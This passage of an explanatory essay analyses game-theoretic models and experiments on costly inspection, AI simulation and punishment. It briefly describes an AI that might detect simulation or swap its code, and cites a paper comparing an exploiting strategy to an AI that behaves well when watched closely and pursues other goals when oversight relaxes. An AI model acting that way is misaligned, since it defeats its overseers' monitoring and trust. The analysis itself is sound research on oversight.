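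There is also an equilibrium in which Bobble defects so often that Alice walks away without simulating. At a fee of $7,000, Bobble must defect at least 72% of the time, because a simulation that finds an honest assistant 28% of the time is worth 28% of $25,000, or $7,000. At a fee of $700, Bobble must defect at least 97% of the time. A lower fee makes this equilibrium easier to upset, but it exists at any positive fee, because Alice learns nothing from a simulation if she is certain that the assistant will defect.

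### When the ability to look does harm

When distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, Kovařík and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition about ties, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides. Results in other games are less favorable.

If one player wins whatever the other loses, simulation can only help the player who simulates. In other games, it can hurt that player. In one of the paper's examples, the simulated player would normally choose the same move whatever the other does, which gives the would-be simulator 2 and the simulated player 1. If the simulator can look for free, the simulated player can switch to a different move, knowing that the simulator will see it and respond. The simulator then gets 1 and the simulated player gets 2. The simulator is worse off for being able to look, even though it doesn't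 have to.

Cheaper inspection can also leave both players worse off. Two people could found a startup that would earn them 100 each, and one of them would protect the joint account with a four-letter password. The other has almost no chance of guessing it and would go to jail after a wrong guess, so the money is safe. But if the second partner can cheaply simulate the first partner's choice of password, the first will refuse to start the business.

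Simulation also has practical weaknesses. Bobble might give Alice fake code, or change the code after she has tested it, and a capable AI might notice that it is in a simulation.

### Learning only a partner's odds

So far, we have assumed that Alice can learn exactly what the assistant will do by simulating it. The later paper by Kovařík and colleagues deals with an AI that uses randomness she cannot predict, so she learns only how likely it is to defect.

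In their example, Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000. If the robot is honest, Alice and Bob split a $40,000 profit equally, and if it isn't, Bob keeps the loan. A simulation costs $2,000. If Alice could foresee the robot's actual move, the earlier reasoning would apply, and the robot would defect 2% of the time while Alice simulated 80% of the time.

If Alice sees only the odds, Bob can submit a robot that defects just under one time in six. At one in six, the loan would break even on average. Alice has already spent the $2,000 on the simulation by the time she sees the odds, so she still lends. Bob prefers such a robot to an honest one whether or not she simulates. But then the loan never earns her enough to cover the simulation, so she stops simulating, and without simulation the only equilibrium is that she doesn't lend.

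Simulation becomes useful again if Alice has a cautious option, such as a safer loan that earns each of them only $10,000 and exposes her to a loss of $25,000. She switches to the safer loan if the robot defects more than about 12% of the time. Bob would rather have the full loan, so he mostly keeps his robot at 12%, which leaves her enough profit to pay for simulations. A more general theorem shows that learning only the odds of the simulated player's actions never makes both players better off if that player sees what the simulator does before acting, as a borrower does. Alice's safer loan helps because the robot can't tell it from the full one.

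### Attackers who look up their victims

The same difficulty appears in a model where the people who check are the potential wrongdoers. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) models owners who hold something valuable and passers-by who can take it or leave it. Everyone is sometimes an owner and sometimes a passer-by. If a passer-by takes the object, the owner either yields or fights, and a fight costs each of them more than they can expect to win. In one simulation, the object is worth 1, a fight costs each side 1.5, and looking up an owner's reputation costs 0.1.

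Some passers-by always take and some always respect the owner's property. Others check, and take only from owners with a reputation for yielding. Checking is useless if all owners behave alike, because passers-by can then choose correctly without it. With the numbers above and accurate reputations, checking is worthwhile only if between about 7% and 90% of owners would fight.

This is why successful deterrence is never evolutionarily stable in their static analysis. If all owners fight and all passers-by check, a passer-by who respects property without checking gets the same result and saves the fee. If all passers-by do this, owners never have to fight, so one who would yield does just as well as one who would fight. Yielders can then become more common by chance until passers-by do better by taking, which with these numbers happens when fewer than 40% of owners would fight. The only stable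 state is the one in which passers-by take and owners yield.

The outcome is better when Berger and De Silva model the population over time, with people occasionally switching to whatever strategy is best at the moment. Suppose checkers see only how an owner responded the last time someone took from them. At first owners differ, so checking is worthwhile. Checkers take from owners who yielded and leave alone those who fought, which makes it worth fighting to keep a reputation. Once almost all owners would fight, passers-by stop checking and respect property. Deterrence remains without the checkers, and the population returns to this state if a few people try something else.

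Trusting cooperators in the donation game lack this protection, because a defector gains as soon as the share of inspectors falls below c/b. An owner who would yield, by contrast, gains nothing while nobody takes, so yielding can spread only by drift. If it does spread, checking becomes worthwhile again once 10% of owners would yield, well before taking without checking does, at 60%.

The checkers didn't vanish completely in simulations with 10,000 agents that copied successful friends, made mistakes and occasionally tried something at random. About 70% of passers-by always respected property and about 20% checked. Deterrence failed when fights did little harm.

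Owners' payoffs fell steadily as checkers saw more past actions, and then collapsed. In another run, checkers saw 35 past actions and respected owners who had fought more than 40% of the time, the rate at which taking brings no gain on average. Owners moved to about that rate and became so alike that checking lost its value, so people who always respected property replaced the checkers. Yielding then became the best choice for owners again, and in the end everyone took and everyone yielded. When checkers see only the last action, a mixture of fighting and yielding does worse than always doing one or the other, so owners stay different enough for checking to be worthwhile until nearly all of them fight.

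Better inspection helps when it catches more defectors, because each check is then more valuable. But measuring exactly how far a partner can be trusted may not help, because partners can then aim for the lowest score that passes.

### Checking often at first and rarely later

Agents that meet repeatedly can also save effort by checking less often. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Most models assume that it learns this move without any effort. In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) instead reduce an agent's payoff each time it checks, because checking can take time. Someone who buys from an online sales agent, for example, has to find out whether its advice was honest.

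They compare tit-for-tat with a strategy that begins the same way but relaxes once its partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three. From then on it cooperates, checking its partner's move in only a quarter of the rounds. If a check reveals a defection, the strategy returns to tit-for-tat for good. The other strategies are always cooperating, always defecting, and one designed to exploit trust, which cooperates until its partner relaxes and then defects.

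With b = 2, c = 1 and 50 rounds on average, the relaxed strategy makes about 15 checks per relationship and tit-for-tat makes 50. The relaxed strategy was the most common one when a check cost anything up to about 0.3. Tit-for-tat did equally well when checks were free and quickly lost ground as they became more expensive. At high costs the population mostly defected, but even then there was more cooperation than without the trust-based strategies. ("Most common" here refers to time. New strategies appear so rarely in this model that the population nearly always consists of just one, and Han and colleagues calculate how long it spends with each.)

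With 20 rounds on average, the relaxed strategy did best at medium stakes. When the stakes were tiny, checks cost too much relative to the gains from cooperation. When they were a thousand times the normal level, almost everyone played the exploiting strategy, because too few rounds remained to make up for one successful betrayal. Longer relationships widened the range of stakes at which the relaxed strategy succeeded.

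Checking rarely can let a betrayal go on for longer. By the model's payoff formulas, an exploiter takes advantage of its partner for four rounds on average if the partner checks in a quarter of rounds, and for about 21 if it checks in 4%. Among agents that relax, exploiting pays better than honesty if they check in fewer than about 3.5% of rounds. This threshold hardly depends on what a check costs, just as Alice's rate of simulation didn't depend on the fee. Han and colleagues found that the strategy did best at a medium rate of checking. They also found that when checks were cheap, agents that relaxed too much could leave the population with less cooperation than if everyone had used the older strategies.

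*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to other games and to agents that sometimes defect by accident. Tit-for-tat answers every accident with a defection, so two such players can lose many rounds of cooperation after one mistake. An agent that rarely checks doesn't notice most accidents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trust-based strategies helped cooperation most when agents made mistakes in 2% to 3% of rounds. Cutting the rate of checking from 25% to 4% reduced cooperation in that game but increased it in games where the temptation to defect is weaker. The paper compares the exploiting strategy to an AI system that behaves well while its developers watch it closely and pursues other goals when they stop.

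Repetition also makes each check more valuable to the agent that pays for it, because catching an exploiter early protects the agent in all later rounds. If a check costs 0.25, inspecting strangers is worthwhile only when more than 25% of them are defectors. By the same formulas, in a 50-round relationship, continuing to check a quarter of the time is worthwhile if about 8% of partners are exploiters.

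Below that share, the free-rider problem is the same as before. In a population where everyone relaxes but still checks occasionally, an agent that never checks saves about 3.7 in payoff per relationship by skipping 15 checks, and loses nothing. The model includes a strategy that always cooperates, which can take over in this way, and defectors can then take over from it. Perret and colleagues note that the rate of checking doesn't evolve in their model, so they can't tell whether agents would gradually relax too much.

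Theorists who study patient, fully rational players reach more hopeful conclusions. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, proved that sufficiently patient players can cooperate almost perfectly whatever the cost of observing each other, because they need to observe only occasionally. But nobody has a reason to observe a player whose action is certain, so these equilibria need some uncertainty. Hino (2020), in *A folk theorem in infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with small observation cost*, shows one way to create it. Two players cooperate, and each decides at random whether to look at what the other did. A player who doesn't look defects from then on. Neither can be sure that the other has looked, so each has a reason to check whether the other is still cooperating. If the observation cost is small enough, very little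 cooperation is lost.

These equilibria are between the same two players and depend on each player knowing the other's strategy. Hino's theorem also requires that an agent gain more by defecting on a cooperator than on a defector. In the donation game, defecting saves c in both cases, so the game narrowly fails this condition.

In Lukyanov (2025), *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, checks become rarer as a partner builds a record of honesty. This pattern is derived from the checker's best choice, not assumed. The checks are public, unlike those in Alice's simulations, so a checker can gain a reputation for vigilance, which it loses the first time it visibly fails to check.

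### What a tenth of the price buys

For strangers who meet once, with b = 3 and c = 1 as before, lowering the cost of inspection, k, from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the share of defectors at the rest point from 10% to 1% and raises every agent's payoff from 1.7 to 1.97. A third of the population still has to inspect. The rest point is still unstable, but each turn of the spiral is about 1.3 times as wide as the last, compared with 2.4 times before.

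A lower inspection cost also delays the spread of defection in a population that starts with half its members inspecting and one defector in a million. The share of inspectors falls below a third after about 70 units of time instead of 7. Defectors reach 1% of the population after about 160 units, when 16% of agents are still inspecting, which is enough for the population to recover. Defectors peak at about 38%, and the inspectors, who lose very little by checking, then drive them out. With the higher inspection cost, the same population ends in universal defection.

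The recovery doesn't last, because inspectors start to decline again as soon as defectors are rare. The next wave of defection begins with only about 7% of the population inspecting, and it is larger than the previous one.

Lowering the cost of inspection, k, helps most when there is also a steady supply of defectors. At k = 0.1, the rest point becomes stable if about 0.8% of cooperators turn into defectors per unit of time. At k = 0.01, about 0.007% is enough, or one in 15,000. The required inflow is roughly proportional to k², so when inspection costs very little, even rare bugs and the occasional swindler could keep about a third of the population inspecting.

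Without such an inflow, lowering k only postpones the problem, because inspectors eventually die out even when k is very small. A lower k does make universal defection easier to escape, since inspectors now need to make up only 0.5% of the population, instead of 5%, to take over from defectors.

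## How far does the comparison with costly punishment hold?

Lowering the cost of inspection delays the return of defectors but doesn't prevent it. People who bear a cost to punish cheats face a similar problem, and since the 1980s psychologists, biologists and economists have proposed several solutions. Not all of these work for inspection, mainly because inspecting costs the same even when everyone cooperates, whereas punishing then costs nothing.

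### Paying to punish

Most experiments on punishment use a public goods game. Each player receives some money and chooses how much of it to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. The group earns most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns most by giving nothing, because each unit given returns less than one unit to the giver.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter added a second stage in which players could fine each other. According to Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook summary of their 2002 experiment, players in groups of four had 20 money units each. In one version, they could give up one unit to take three from someone who had contributed little. At first, players contributed slightly more than half of their money when they couldn't punish and close to 60% when they could. According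 to Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, contributions soon fell to very low levels without punishment and rose to almost all of the players' money with it, even when players knew they would never meet again.

In costly peer punishment, individuals pay to fine defectors after they defect. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reports that the further players' contributions fell below the group's standard, the more heavily others fined them. Punishment doesn't clearly benefit the group, though, because in short experiments the fines and the cost of imposing them often exceed the gains from extra cooperation.

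Punishment is also less effective when it costs more. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* describes groups of ten that passed through several generations of players. The first generation, all newcomers, gave about 45 cents each. When a punishment cost 1 cent, contributions stayed high. At 2 cents they fell and then recovered after three or four generations, and at 5 cents they were fairly low after nine generations.

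Punishment increases giving partly because people expect others to give, apart from any fear of being fined themselves. In *Punishing free riders*, Shinada and Yamagishi (2007) gave students at Hokkaido University 800 yen each and let them decide how much to pass on to two other players. Students gave 240 yen on average when there were no fines, 346 when they believed that they alone could be fined, and 435 when all three players could be. The increase from 346 to 435 came from students who gave more because they expected the others to give. The experimenters imposed the fines, so no player had to pay to punish another.

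Inspection could reassure people in the same way, but those who are confident that others are keeping defectors away have less reason to inspect.

### Who punishes those who do not punish?

A peer punisher alone bears the loss from punishing, while the whole group benefits. Shinada and Yamagishi trace the resulting second-order free-rider problem to a 1980 article by Pamela Oliver, and Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe how cooperators who don't punish can exploit those who do. They also cite a result from Boyd and Richerson's 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*: even if punishers gain more than they lose by punishing, punishment can't spread beyond a modest share of the population. Inspection has a similar limit, since only a third of the population inspects at the rest point.

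One solution, which Boyd and Richerson also considered, is to punish non-punishers too. But if people punish everyone who breaks a rule and everyone who fails to enforce it, they can keep any rule in place, including a harmful one. This is why Boyd and Richerson's title includes the words "or anything else".

Punishing non-punishers is also costly, so some agents will leave it to others, and someone would have to punish those agents too. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, add that when everyone contributes, nobody can tell who would have punished a defector. Non-punishers can then become more common by chance until defectors can invade.

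The regress may still end, because agents need to punish less often at each further level. If almost everyone contributes and punishes, there are few non-punishers to punish, and even fewer agents who let them off. At some level, an agent gains so little by not punishing that a weak force can outweigh the gain. In Henrich and Boyd's model, that force is a slight tendency to copy what most people do.

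Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues note in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* that players in experiments usually fine free riders but refuse to fine those who cooperate without punishing, so even second-order punishment is rare.

If the same players meet repeatedly, the second-order free-rider problem may not arise. *When Punishment Pays* shows that under conditions typical of many experiments, punishing is in the punisher's own interest, because the punisher shares in whatever a reformed free rider later contributes. This works only if the relationship lasts, as with the repeated checks in Han and colleagues' model. If strangers meet only once, someone else benefits from the reform.

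### When defectors become rare

To compare inspection with punishment, we can replace the inspectors in the donation game with peer punishers, who cooperate with everyone and then spend 1 to fine a defecting partner 3, the same rate as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. The other numbers are as before (b = 3, c = 1 and k = 0.1), and z is again the share of defectors.

| | Peer punisher | Inspector |
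|---|---|---|
| Pays | 1 for each defector it meets | 0.1 at every meeting |
| Gains directly from paying | Nothing | z, from the losses it avoids |
| Earns less than a trusting cooperator by | z | 0.1 − z |
| Loses most to free riders when | Defectors are common | Defectors are absent |
| Share needed to deter defection | 33% | 33% |
| Share needed to outdo defectors, without trusting cooperators | 50% | 5% |
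| Can others tell who skips it when nobody defects? | No | Only a partner, if at all |

Inspection and peer punishment each make defecting worse than trusting once a third of the population uses it. But peer punishers do badly when defectors are common, while inspectors do badly when defectors are rare. A lone punisher among defectors loses 2 per meeting, 1 by cooperating and 1 by imposing the fine, and punishers must make up half of the population before they do better than defectors. A lone inspector among defectors loses only 0.1 per meeting.

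Once defectors are rare, punishment is much easier to sustain than inspection. Suppose half of the population punishes, the other half trusts, and one agent in a thousand defects. The defectors die out, and the ratio of punishers to trusting cooperators falls by only about 0.2% in the process. It would take about 170 successive invasions to bring the share of punishers down to a third. The share of inspectors falls from a half to a third in about seven units of time, even if no defector appears.

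Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson's 2003 paper *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* centres on an asymmetry between cooperating and punishing. A cooperator's disadvantage relative to a defector does not depend on how many defectors there are, but a punisher's disadvantage relative to a non-punisher shrinks as defectors become rare, because there are fewer of them to punish. When defectors are rare, a weak opposing force, such as competition between groups, can therefore preserve punishment.

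Inspection lacks this property because an inspector loses some payoff at every meeting, whether or not there is anything to find. To preserve inspection, an opposing force would have to add almost 0.1 to an inspector's payoff at every meeting, about 5% of what it earns, for as long as the peace lasted.

The cost of inspection also doesn't fall at higher levels of the regress. To find out whether a partner inspects others, an agent has to inspect that partner, which costs the same even if nearly all partners do inspect. The exception would be a single inspection that reveals both whether a partner cooperates and whether it inspects, as reading its source code might.

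### Paying before anyone cheats

Inspection is more like pool punishment than peer punishment. In pool punishment, individuals pay in advance into a fund for fining defectors. Sigmund and colleagues compare this to paying for a police force, and peer punishment to taking the law into one's own hands. They note that the first experiment on public goods with punishment, which Toshio Yamagishi published in 1986, used a pool. Players decided whether to pay into it before they decided whether to contribute to the public good.

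Pool punishers pay the same amount whether or not there are defectors, so a contributor who doesn't pay into the pool always earns more than one who does. Inspectors avoid being cheated, but once defectors are gone, they too earn less than contributors who don't inspect.

A pool has an advantage over peer punishment, however. Everyone chooses whether to pay into it before the joint effort begins, so it is clear who hasn't paid even if everybody then cooperates. The pool can fine non-payers along with defectors.

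Sigmund and colleagues modelled both kinds of punishment in a population of 100 players, who form random groups of five. Each player can contribute 1 unit, which the game triples and divides among the other four members, so if all contribute, each earns 2. Players can also stay out and earn 1. A pool punisher pays 0.7 in advance, and each one adds 0.7 to the fine on every defector in the group. A peer punisher pays 0.7 afterwards for each defector it fines, and each fine is 0.7. Players tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally choose a strategy at random.

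The table shows the share of the population that punishes in the long run, calculated from their formulas for the case where players always copy the more successful and hardly ever experiment.

| Available punishment | No fines for cooperators who don't punish | Fines for them too |
|---|---|---|
| Pool only | 14% | 100% |
| Peer only | 94% | 94% |
| Both | 95% peer, 0.3% pool | 100% pool |

If cooperators don't face fines for not punishing, pool punishment fails for the same reason that inspection does. Peer punishment does much better. Without defectors, peer punishers earn the same as other contributors, so their number can fall only by chance, which takes longer in larger populations. In simulations, peer punishment still broke down occasionally. Second-order free riders invaded, then defectors, then players who stayed out, before peer punishment returned.

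Fining players who don't pay into the punishment fund reverses the result. Pool punishers take over, and their regime is very stable. They earn 1.3 each, compared with 2 under peer punishment, because they keep paying into the fund when there is nobody left to fine. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Does the order of punishment matter*, likewise summarise earlier research as showing that stable cooperation depends on a pool that also punishes second-order free riders.

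Both kinds of punishment emerge only if players can stay out of the game. If everyone has to play, everyone ends up defecting. Players who stay out earn 1, while defectors playing each other earn nothing, so staying out spreads, and cooperation can begin again once few defectors are left. The same option would let the population in the donation game escape universal defection, but it wouldn't stop inspectors from disappearing again.

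Inspection as modelled so far corresponds to the pool without fines for non-payers. Fines make the pool more stable, but to fine those who don't inspect, a population would need to know who has inspected. Unlike a payment into a fund, an inspection may leave no trace that others can see. Sigmund and colleagues also leave open how a pool forms.

### Voting for a tax

Hilbe and colleagues tested whether people would choose an authority that fines non-payers. In November 2012, 125 first-year biology students at the University of Kiel played 35 rounds of a public goods game in groups of five. In each round they could stay out and receive €0.40. Those who took part could pay a tax, which ranged from about €0.15 if all five paid to about €0.50 if only one did. If at least one player paid, an authority fined defectors €1. Players learned whether the authority existed before they decided whether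 to put €0.50 into a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and shared out among the participants.

One set of rules had the authority fine only players who didn't contribute to the pot, and the other had it fine tax evaders too. Students played five rounds under each set in the second of the experiment's three blocks. When the authority didn't fine tax evaders, 61% of players contributed to the pot, and players earned €0.63 per round on average. When it did, 96.5% contributed, and average earnings rose to €0.86, even though more players were paying the tax.

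In the last 15 rounds, the students could choose between the two authorities. In ten groups, each student picked one in every round and played only with others who had picked the same one. In the other 15 groups, the students held a secret ballot, and the majority's choice applied to everyone for all 15 rounds.

Eight of the ten groups that chose individually began with a majority against fining tax evaders, although all ten had earned more when evaders were fined. Twelve of the 15 groups that held a ballot voted for fines. Over all 15 rounds, students who chose individually spent 36% of their time under an authority that fined tax evaders and earned €0.64 per round. Students who held a ballot spent 80% of their time under such an authority and earned €0.86 per round.

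Students who chose individually did learn, as the share who preferred the authority that fined tax evaders rose from about 20% in the first five rounds to about 55% in the last five. Their questionnaires suggest that they had hoped everyone would eventually play fair without any authority. None of their groups managed this for all 15 rounds, and only one of the groups that voted did.

Hilbe and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The ballot committed students for 15 rounds, which may have made them think further ahead, and it let them bind each other, which may have made them think about the group. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate the two explanations. A single taxpayer was also enough to set up the authority, whereas deterring defectors by inspection takes a third of the population.

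A population of cooperators could vote in the same way to make inspection compulsory. The students' authority could enforce its tax because it knew who had paid, and a rule that everyone must inspect would need a similar record of who had inspected.

### Sharing the duty at random

Chen and colleagues propose that cooperators take turns punishing, so that none has to punish all the time. In their model, a randomly chosen fraction of the cooperators in each group act as punishers. If a group has at least one punisher, every defector in it pays a fine, and the punishers share a cost equal to the total fines.

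If groups form at random, and the fine and the chance of having to punish are large enough, this produces two stable outcomes, full cooperation and full defection. The population reaches full cooperation only if the initial share of cooperators is high enough, and that share must be more than half.

Random duty also works for inspection. Suppose every cooperator has to inspect each partner with probability p. When there are no defectors, a cooperator earns b − c − pk and a newcomer that defects earns (1 − p)b. Cooperators do better if p is greater than c/(b − k), or about 34.5% with the usual numbers. At that rate, each cooperator loses only about 0.035 per meeting to inspection, and no permanent group of inspectors has to do all the work.

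Universal defection is stable here too. If cooperators inspect half of their partners, they outdo defectors once they make up more than 55% of the population. If they inspect 40%, that threshold rises to 80%.

Chen and colleagues also placed 10,000 players on a grid, where each interacts only with its neighbours. In one set of runs, cooperators who never punished survived only in small clusters among the defectors, and cooperators who always punished lost to them. When each cooperator punished with a probability of one half, the defectors disappeared. Constant punishment failed because it is very costly at the border between cooperators and defectors, where each punisher faces many defectors. Inspecting a defector costs the same as inspecting anyone else, so inspecting every partner is wasteful but doesn't ruin the inspectors.

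Random duty doesn't solve the free-rider problem, however, because Chen and colleagues assume that every cooperator accepts its turn. In the inspection version, a cooperator that ignores its turns when defectors are absent saves pk per meeting, or 0.05 if p is one half. Such agents would spread just as trusting cooperators do. Random duty reduces the burden of inspection and shares it more fairly, but some other mechanism has to make agents take their turns.

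Punishers can also share the burden by acting together. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, start from the observation that people often gang up on free riders when that is a cost-effective way to sustain cooperation. This protects punishers from the heavy losses they suffer when they are few. Inspectors hardly need that protection, since their trouble arises when defectors are few. Acting together would then help them only if several agents could use the result of one inspection.

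### Shutting defectors out

Punishers can also gain from punishing if it keeps defectors from the shared benefit. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, give the example of a pie provided by some members of a group. If providers turn away those who gave nothing, there is more pie for everyone else, including the providers who turned them away.

Their model is a public goods game like the one above, except that players also receive a share of their own contribution. In a group of five where each contribution of 1 triples in value, four contributors and one defector each receive 2.4 from the pot. If one contributor excludes the defector, the four contributors receive 3 each, so the excluder gains 0.5 after giving up 0.1 to do this.

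The other contributors gain 0.6 and pay nothing, so within any one group they still do better than the excluder. But excluders can earn more on average across all groups, because an excluder's group always has someone to remove defectors, while other cooperators sometimes end up in groups with no excluder. By the model's payoff formulas, defectors can't invade if more than about 4.5% of the population excludes. As long as a few defectors keep turning up, the share of excluders grows relative to other cooperators until it reaches about 45% of the population. It then stays close to that level, well above the 4.5% threshold.

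Exclusion can persist where peer punishment doesn't because it has a private benefit. It can also persist where inspection doesn't, because its benefit and cost are both proportional to the number of defectors, so whether the benefit exceeds the cost doesn't depend on how rare defectors are.

This holds only if excluders can recognise defectors at no cost. Sasaki and Uchida note that if monitoring has a cost, cooperators who don't exclude do better than excluders, and full cooperation based on exclusion is no longer stable. In their model, if one player in a thousand defects, an excluder gains at most about 0.002 per round, so any higher monitoring cost outweighs that gain.

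Inspectors already exclude defectors by refusing to deal with them, and the three-strategy model counts the losses they avoid this way. So exclusion adds no further benefit for an inspector whose information is costly.

### Punishing by withholding help

Tying punishment to reputation is another way to make it benefit the punisher. In 2004, the anthropologists Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd published *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* in Nature. In their model, people first decide whether to contribute to a public good and then have repeated chances to help one another. Some contribute and then refuse help to anyone who didn't. By refusing, they punish free riders and keep what they would have given, so they do better than contributors who go on helping free riders.

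The political scientist James Fowler disputed the claim in the title. In *Human cooperation*, a comment published in Nature the following year, he argued that the model included no second-order free riders, meaning people who receive help but don't give it. He wrote that cooperation breaks down if such people enter a simplified version of the model. Panchanathan and Boyd replied in the same journal.

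The main question is whether people who refuse to help lose their good reputation. If contributing to the public good is enough to keep a good reputation, someone can contribute, never help anyone, and still receive help, and others will copy them. But if refusing to help a person of good standing ruins one's own reputation, the refuser loses more from missing out on help than they gain by refusing, so Fowler's free riders don't spread. Under this rule, people must be able to tell a justified refusal, aimed at someone who didn't contribute, from a selfish one. To do that, they need to know the reputations of both the person who refused and the person who asked for help.

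The agents that undermine inspection are trusting cooperators, who help everybody, rather than Fowler's free riders. In Panchanathan and Boyd's model, agents who help everybody do worse than those who withhold help from free riders, but the model assumes that finding out who contributed doesn't reduce anyone's payoff. If it does, the agents who find out do worse than trusting cooperators whenever free riders are rare.

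Reputation could still support inspection if agents lost good standing for failing to inspect. This is harder to arrange than a penalty for refusing help. Someone who is refused help knows it and can tell others, but when an agent skips an inspection and its partner turns out to be honest, the deal goes well and nobody has anything to report.

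## Do people and AI agents keep paying to check in experiments?

The argument that inspection dies out so far rests on models whose agents drift towards whatever earns more. Real people may inspect their partners out of habit or caution, and AI agents may do so because of how their developers trained them. Experiments can show whether agents buy fewer checks as the price rises, whether checks make partners more honest, whether agents that don't check benefit too, and whether agents stop checking once their partners prove reliable. The cycle also requires defection to return after checking stops, which no experiment has yet tested.

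### Paying to look at a stranger

In *Know Thy Neighbor*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2014) studied 120 students in Lausanne, in groups of 20. Each student started with four neighbours in a network and chose one action, cooperate or defect, towards all of them. Two cooperators earned 10 points each, and two defectors earned nothing. A defector earned 20 from a cooperator, who lost 10. These are donation game payoffs with b = 20 and c = 10.

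In each period, students could drop one neighbour or ask for a link to a random stranger. Before accepting a new link, they could pay to see what the stranger had chosen in that period. A check cost 0, 4 or 8 points, depending on the group. Each group played 15 periods, then another 15 in a new network at the same price.

| Price of a check | Cooperation in the last five periods | Cooperation in the final period | Share of possible new partners that cooperators checked |
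|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | about 80% | 95% |
| 4 | 57% | 55% | below 80% |
| 8 | 38% | 35% | about 60% |

Cooperation started just below one half at every price, so the groups differed only in how they changed afterward. Defectors almost stopped checking once it cost anything, because they lost nothing by meeting another defector.

In the three-strategy model, defecting earns less than cooperating when the share of agents that check and refuse defectors exceeds c/b, here one half. Multiplying the first and last columns of results gives a rough estimate of that share: about 71% when checks were free, less than 46% at 4 points and about 23% at 8 points. Cooperation rose strongly when checks were free, rose a little at 4 points and did not rise at 8 points. The model fits the experiment only loosely, because links could last for several periods and students could drop a neighbour without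 paying for a check.

Antonioni and colleagues argue that students cooperated less at the higher price because defection could go undetected. Students also became wary of new links. They ended with about six neighbours each when checks were free but fewer than four when a check cost 8 points, so cooperators had more trouble finding each other. At 4 points, some networks ended with a clear majority of cooperators and others with mostly defectors. With only six groups in the experiment, the averages at that price could easily have been different.

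### Investors who don't look

*Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers* (Duffy, Xie and Lee, 2011) comes closer to showing who benefits from checks. In its game, an investor either keeps a sum of money or hands it to a trustee. Money handed over grows, and the trustee then returns part of it or keeps it all. Players were matched with a random, anonymous partner in every period.

When investors knew nothing about trustees' pasts, they trusted about a third of the time, and trustees reciprocated about as often. Both rates rose significantly when investors could see a trustee's full record for free. In another version, investors had to pay a small fee to see the record, and trustees didn't know who had paid. Only about a quarter of investors bought the record, but trust and reciprocity were still significantly higher than without records.

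Deterrence was a public good in this game, which people played for real money. The trustees could not single out investors who hadn't looked, so any improvement in the trustees' behaviour also benefited the three quarters of investors who didn't pay to look.

A quarter of investors checking may have been enough because records last. In Duffy and colleagues' game, a trustee who kept the money could lose an investor several periods later. If a quarter of investors look in each period, the chance that none of a trustee's next ten investors looks is about 6%. In the donation game, an inspection reveals only what a partner will do in the current meeting. A population that keeps records may therefore need fewer inspectors than one that has to inspect partners at every meeting.

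### Groups that checked and still failed to cooperate

Camera and Casari (2018), in *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games*, found no such benefit. They put 120 students in Indiana and Iowa into groups of four, whose members met in random, anonymous pairs. In each pair, one student could give up 6 points so that the other gained 12. After each round, the game had a 93% chance of continuing.

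In one version, students could pay 1 point to see what their partner had done in the previous six rounds. In another, the recipient could pay 1 point to report how the partner had behaved, which added to a record that later partners saw for free. Students used both options heavily. But these groups cooperated no more than groups without monitoring, and those that could build the public record cooperated even less.

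Camera and Casari attribute this to a coordination problem. Full cooperation and full defection were both equilibria, with or without records, and knowing a partner's past actions doesn't determine which one the group will choose. They suggest that strangers also need some means of enforcement.

The records' design may also have played a part. They listed refusals without giving the reason, so a student who refused to help a known defector looked just like a defector. The same problem arises in Panchanathan and Boyd's theory of reputation. It did not arise for Duffy and colleagues' investors, because only trustees had records, so an investor could refuse a trustee without harming their own reputation.

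The heavy use of reports is still evidence against the most pessimistic view of second-order free riding. A student who paid for a report helped whoever met that partner next. But the groups were so small that the student had a one in three chance of meeting the same partner again in the next round.

Information can also do harm if players cannot exclude free riders. Liu, Sonntag and Zizzo (2020) let players in a repeated public goods game choose whether to see what the others had contributed. Almost all did when it was free, and about a third did when they had to pay. Cooperation declined more slowly when players had to opt in to see the contributions than when they saw them by default. In such a game, a player who spots a free rider can usually respond only by giving less, which hurts the whole group.

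### Paying to pass on a warning

Agents can make inspection cheaper for everyone by sharing what they have learned, but sharing may also cost something. Hoffmann, Kittel and Larsen (2020), in *Information exchange in laboratory markets*, tested whether people would pay that cost. They ran 20 markets in Vienna with 180 participants. In each market, three investors dealt with six trustees for at least 24 rounds. An investor could send a trustee up to 10 tokens, which were tripled, and the trustee decided how many to send back.

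In half of the markets, an investor could then tell the other two investors how the trustee had behaved. The price varied at random from 0 to 1 token in each round. Investors shared this information in 44% of all cases. They shared very often when it was free, but in only 8.9% of cases when it cost a whole token, which was worth about €0.10, or 0.3% of a participant's average earnings.

In some markets the investors also competed with each other. Every eight rounds, the investor with the highest earnings received a €10 bonus and the investor with the second-highest received €5, so a warning could help a rival win. Competition made investors about 20 percentage points less likely to share.

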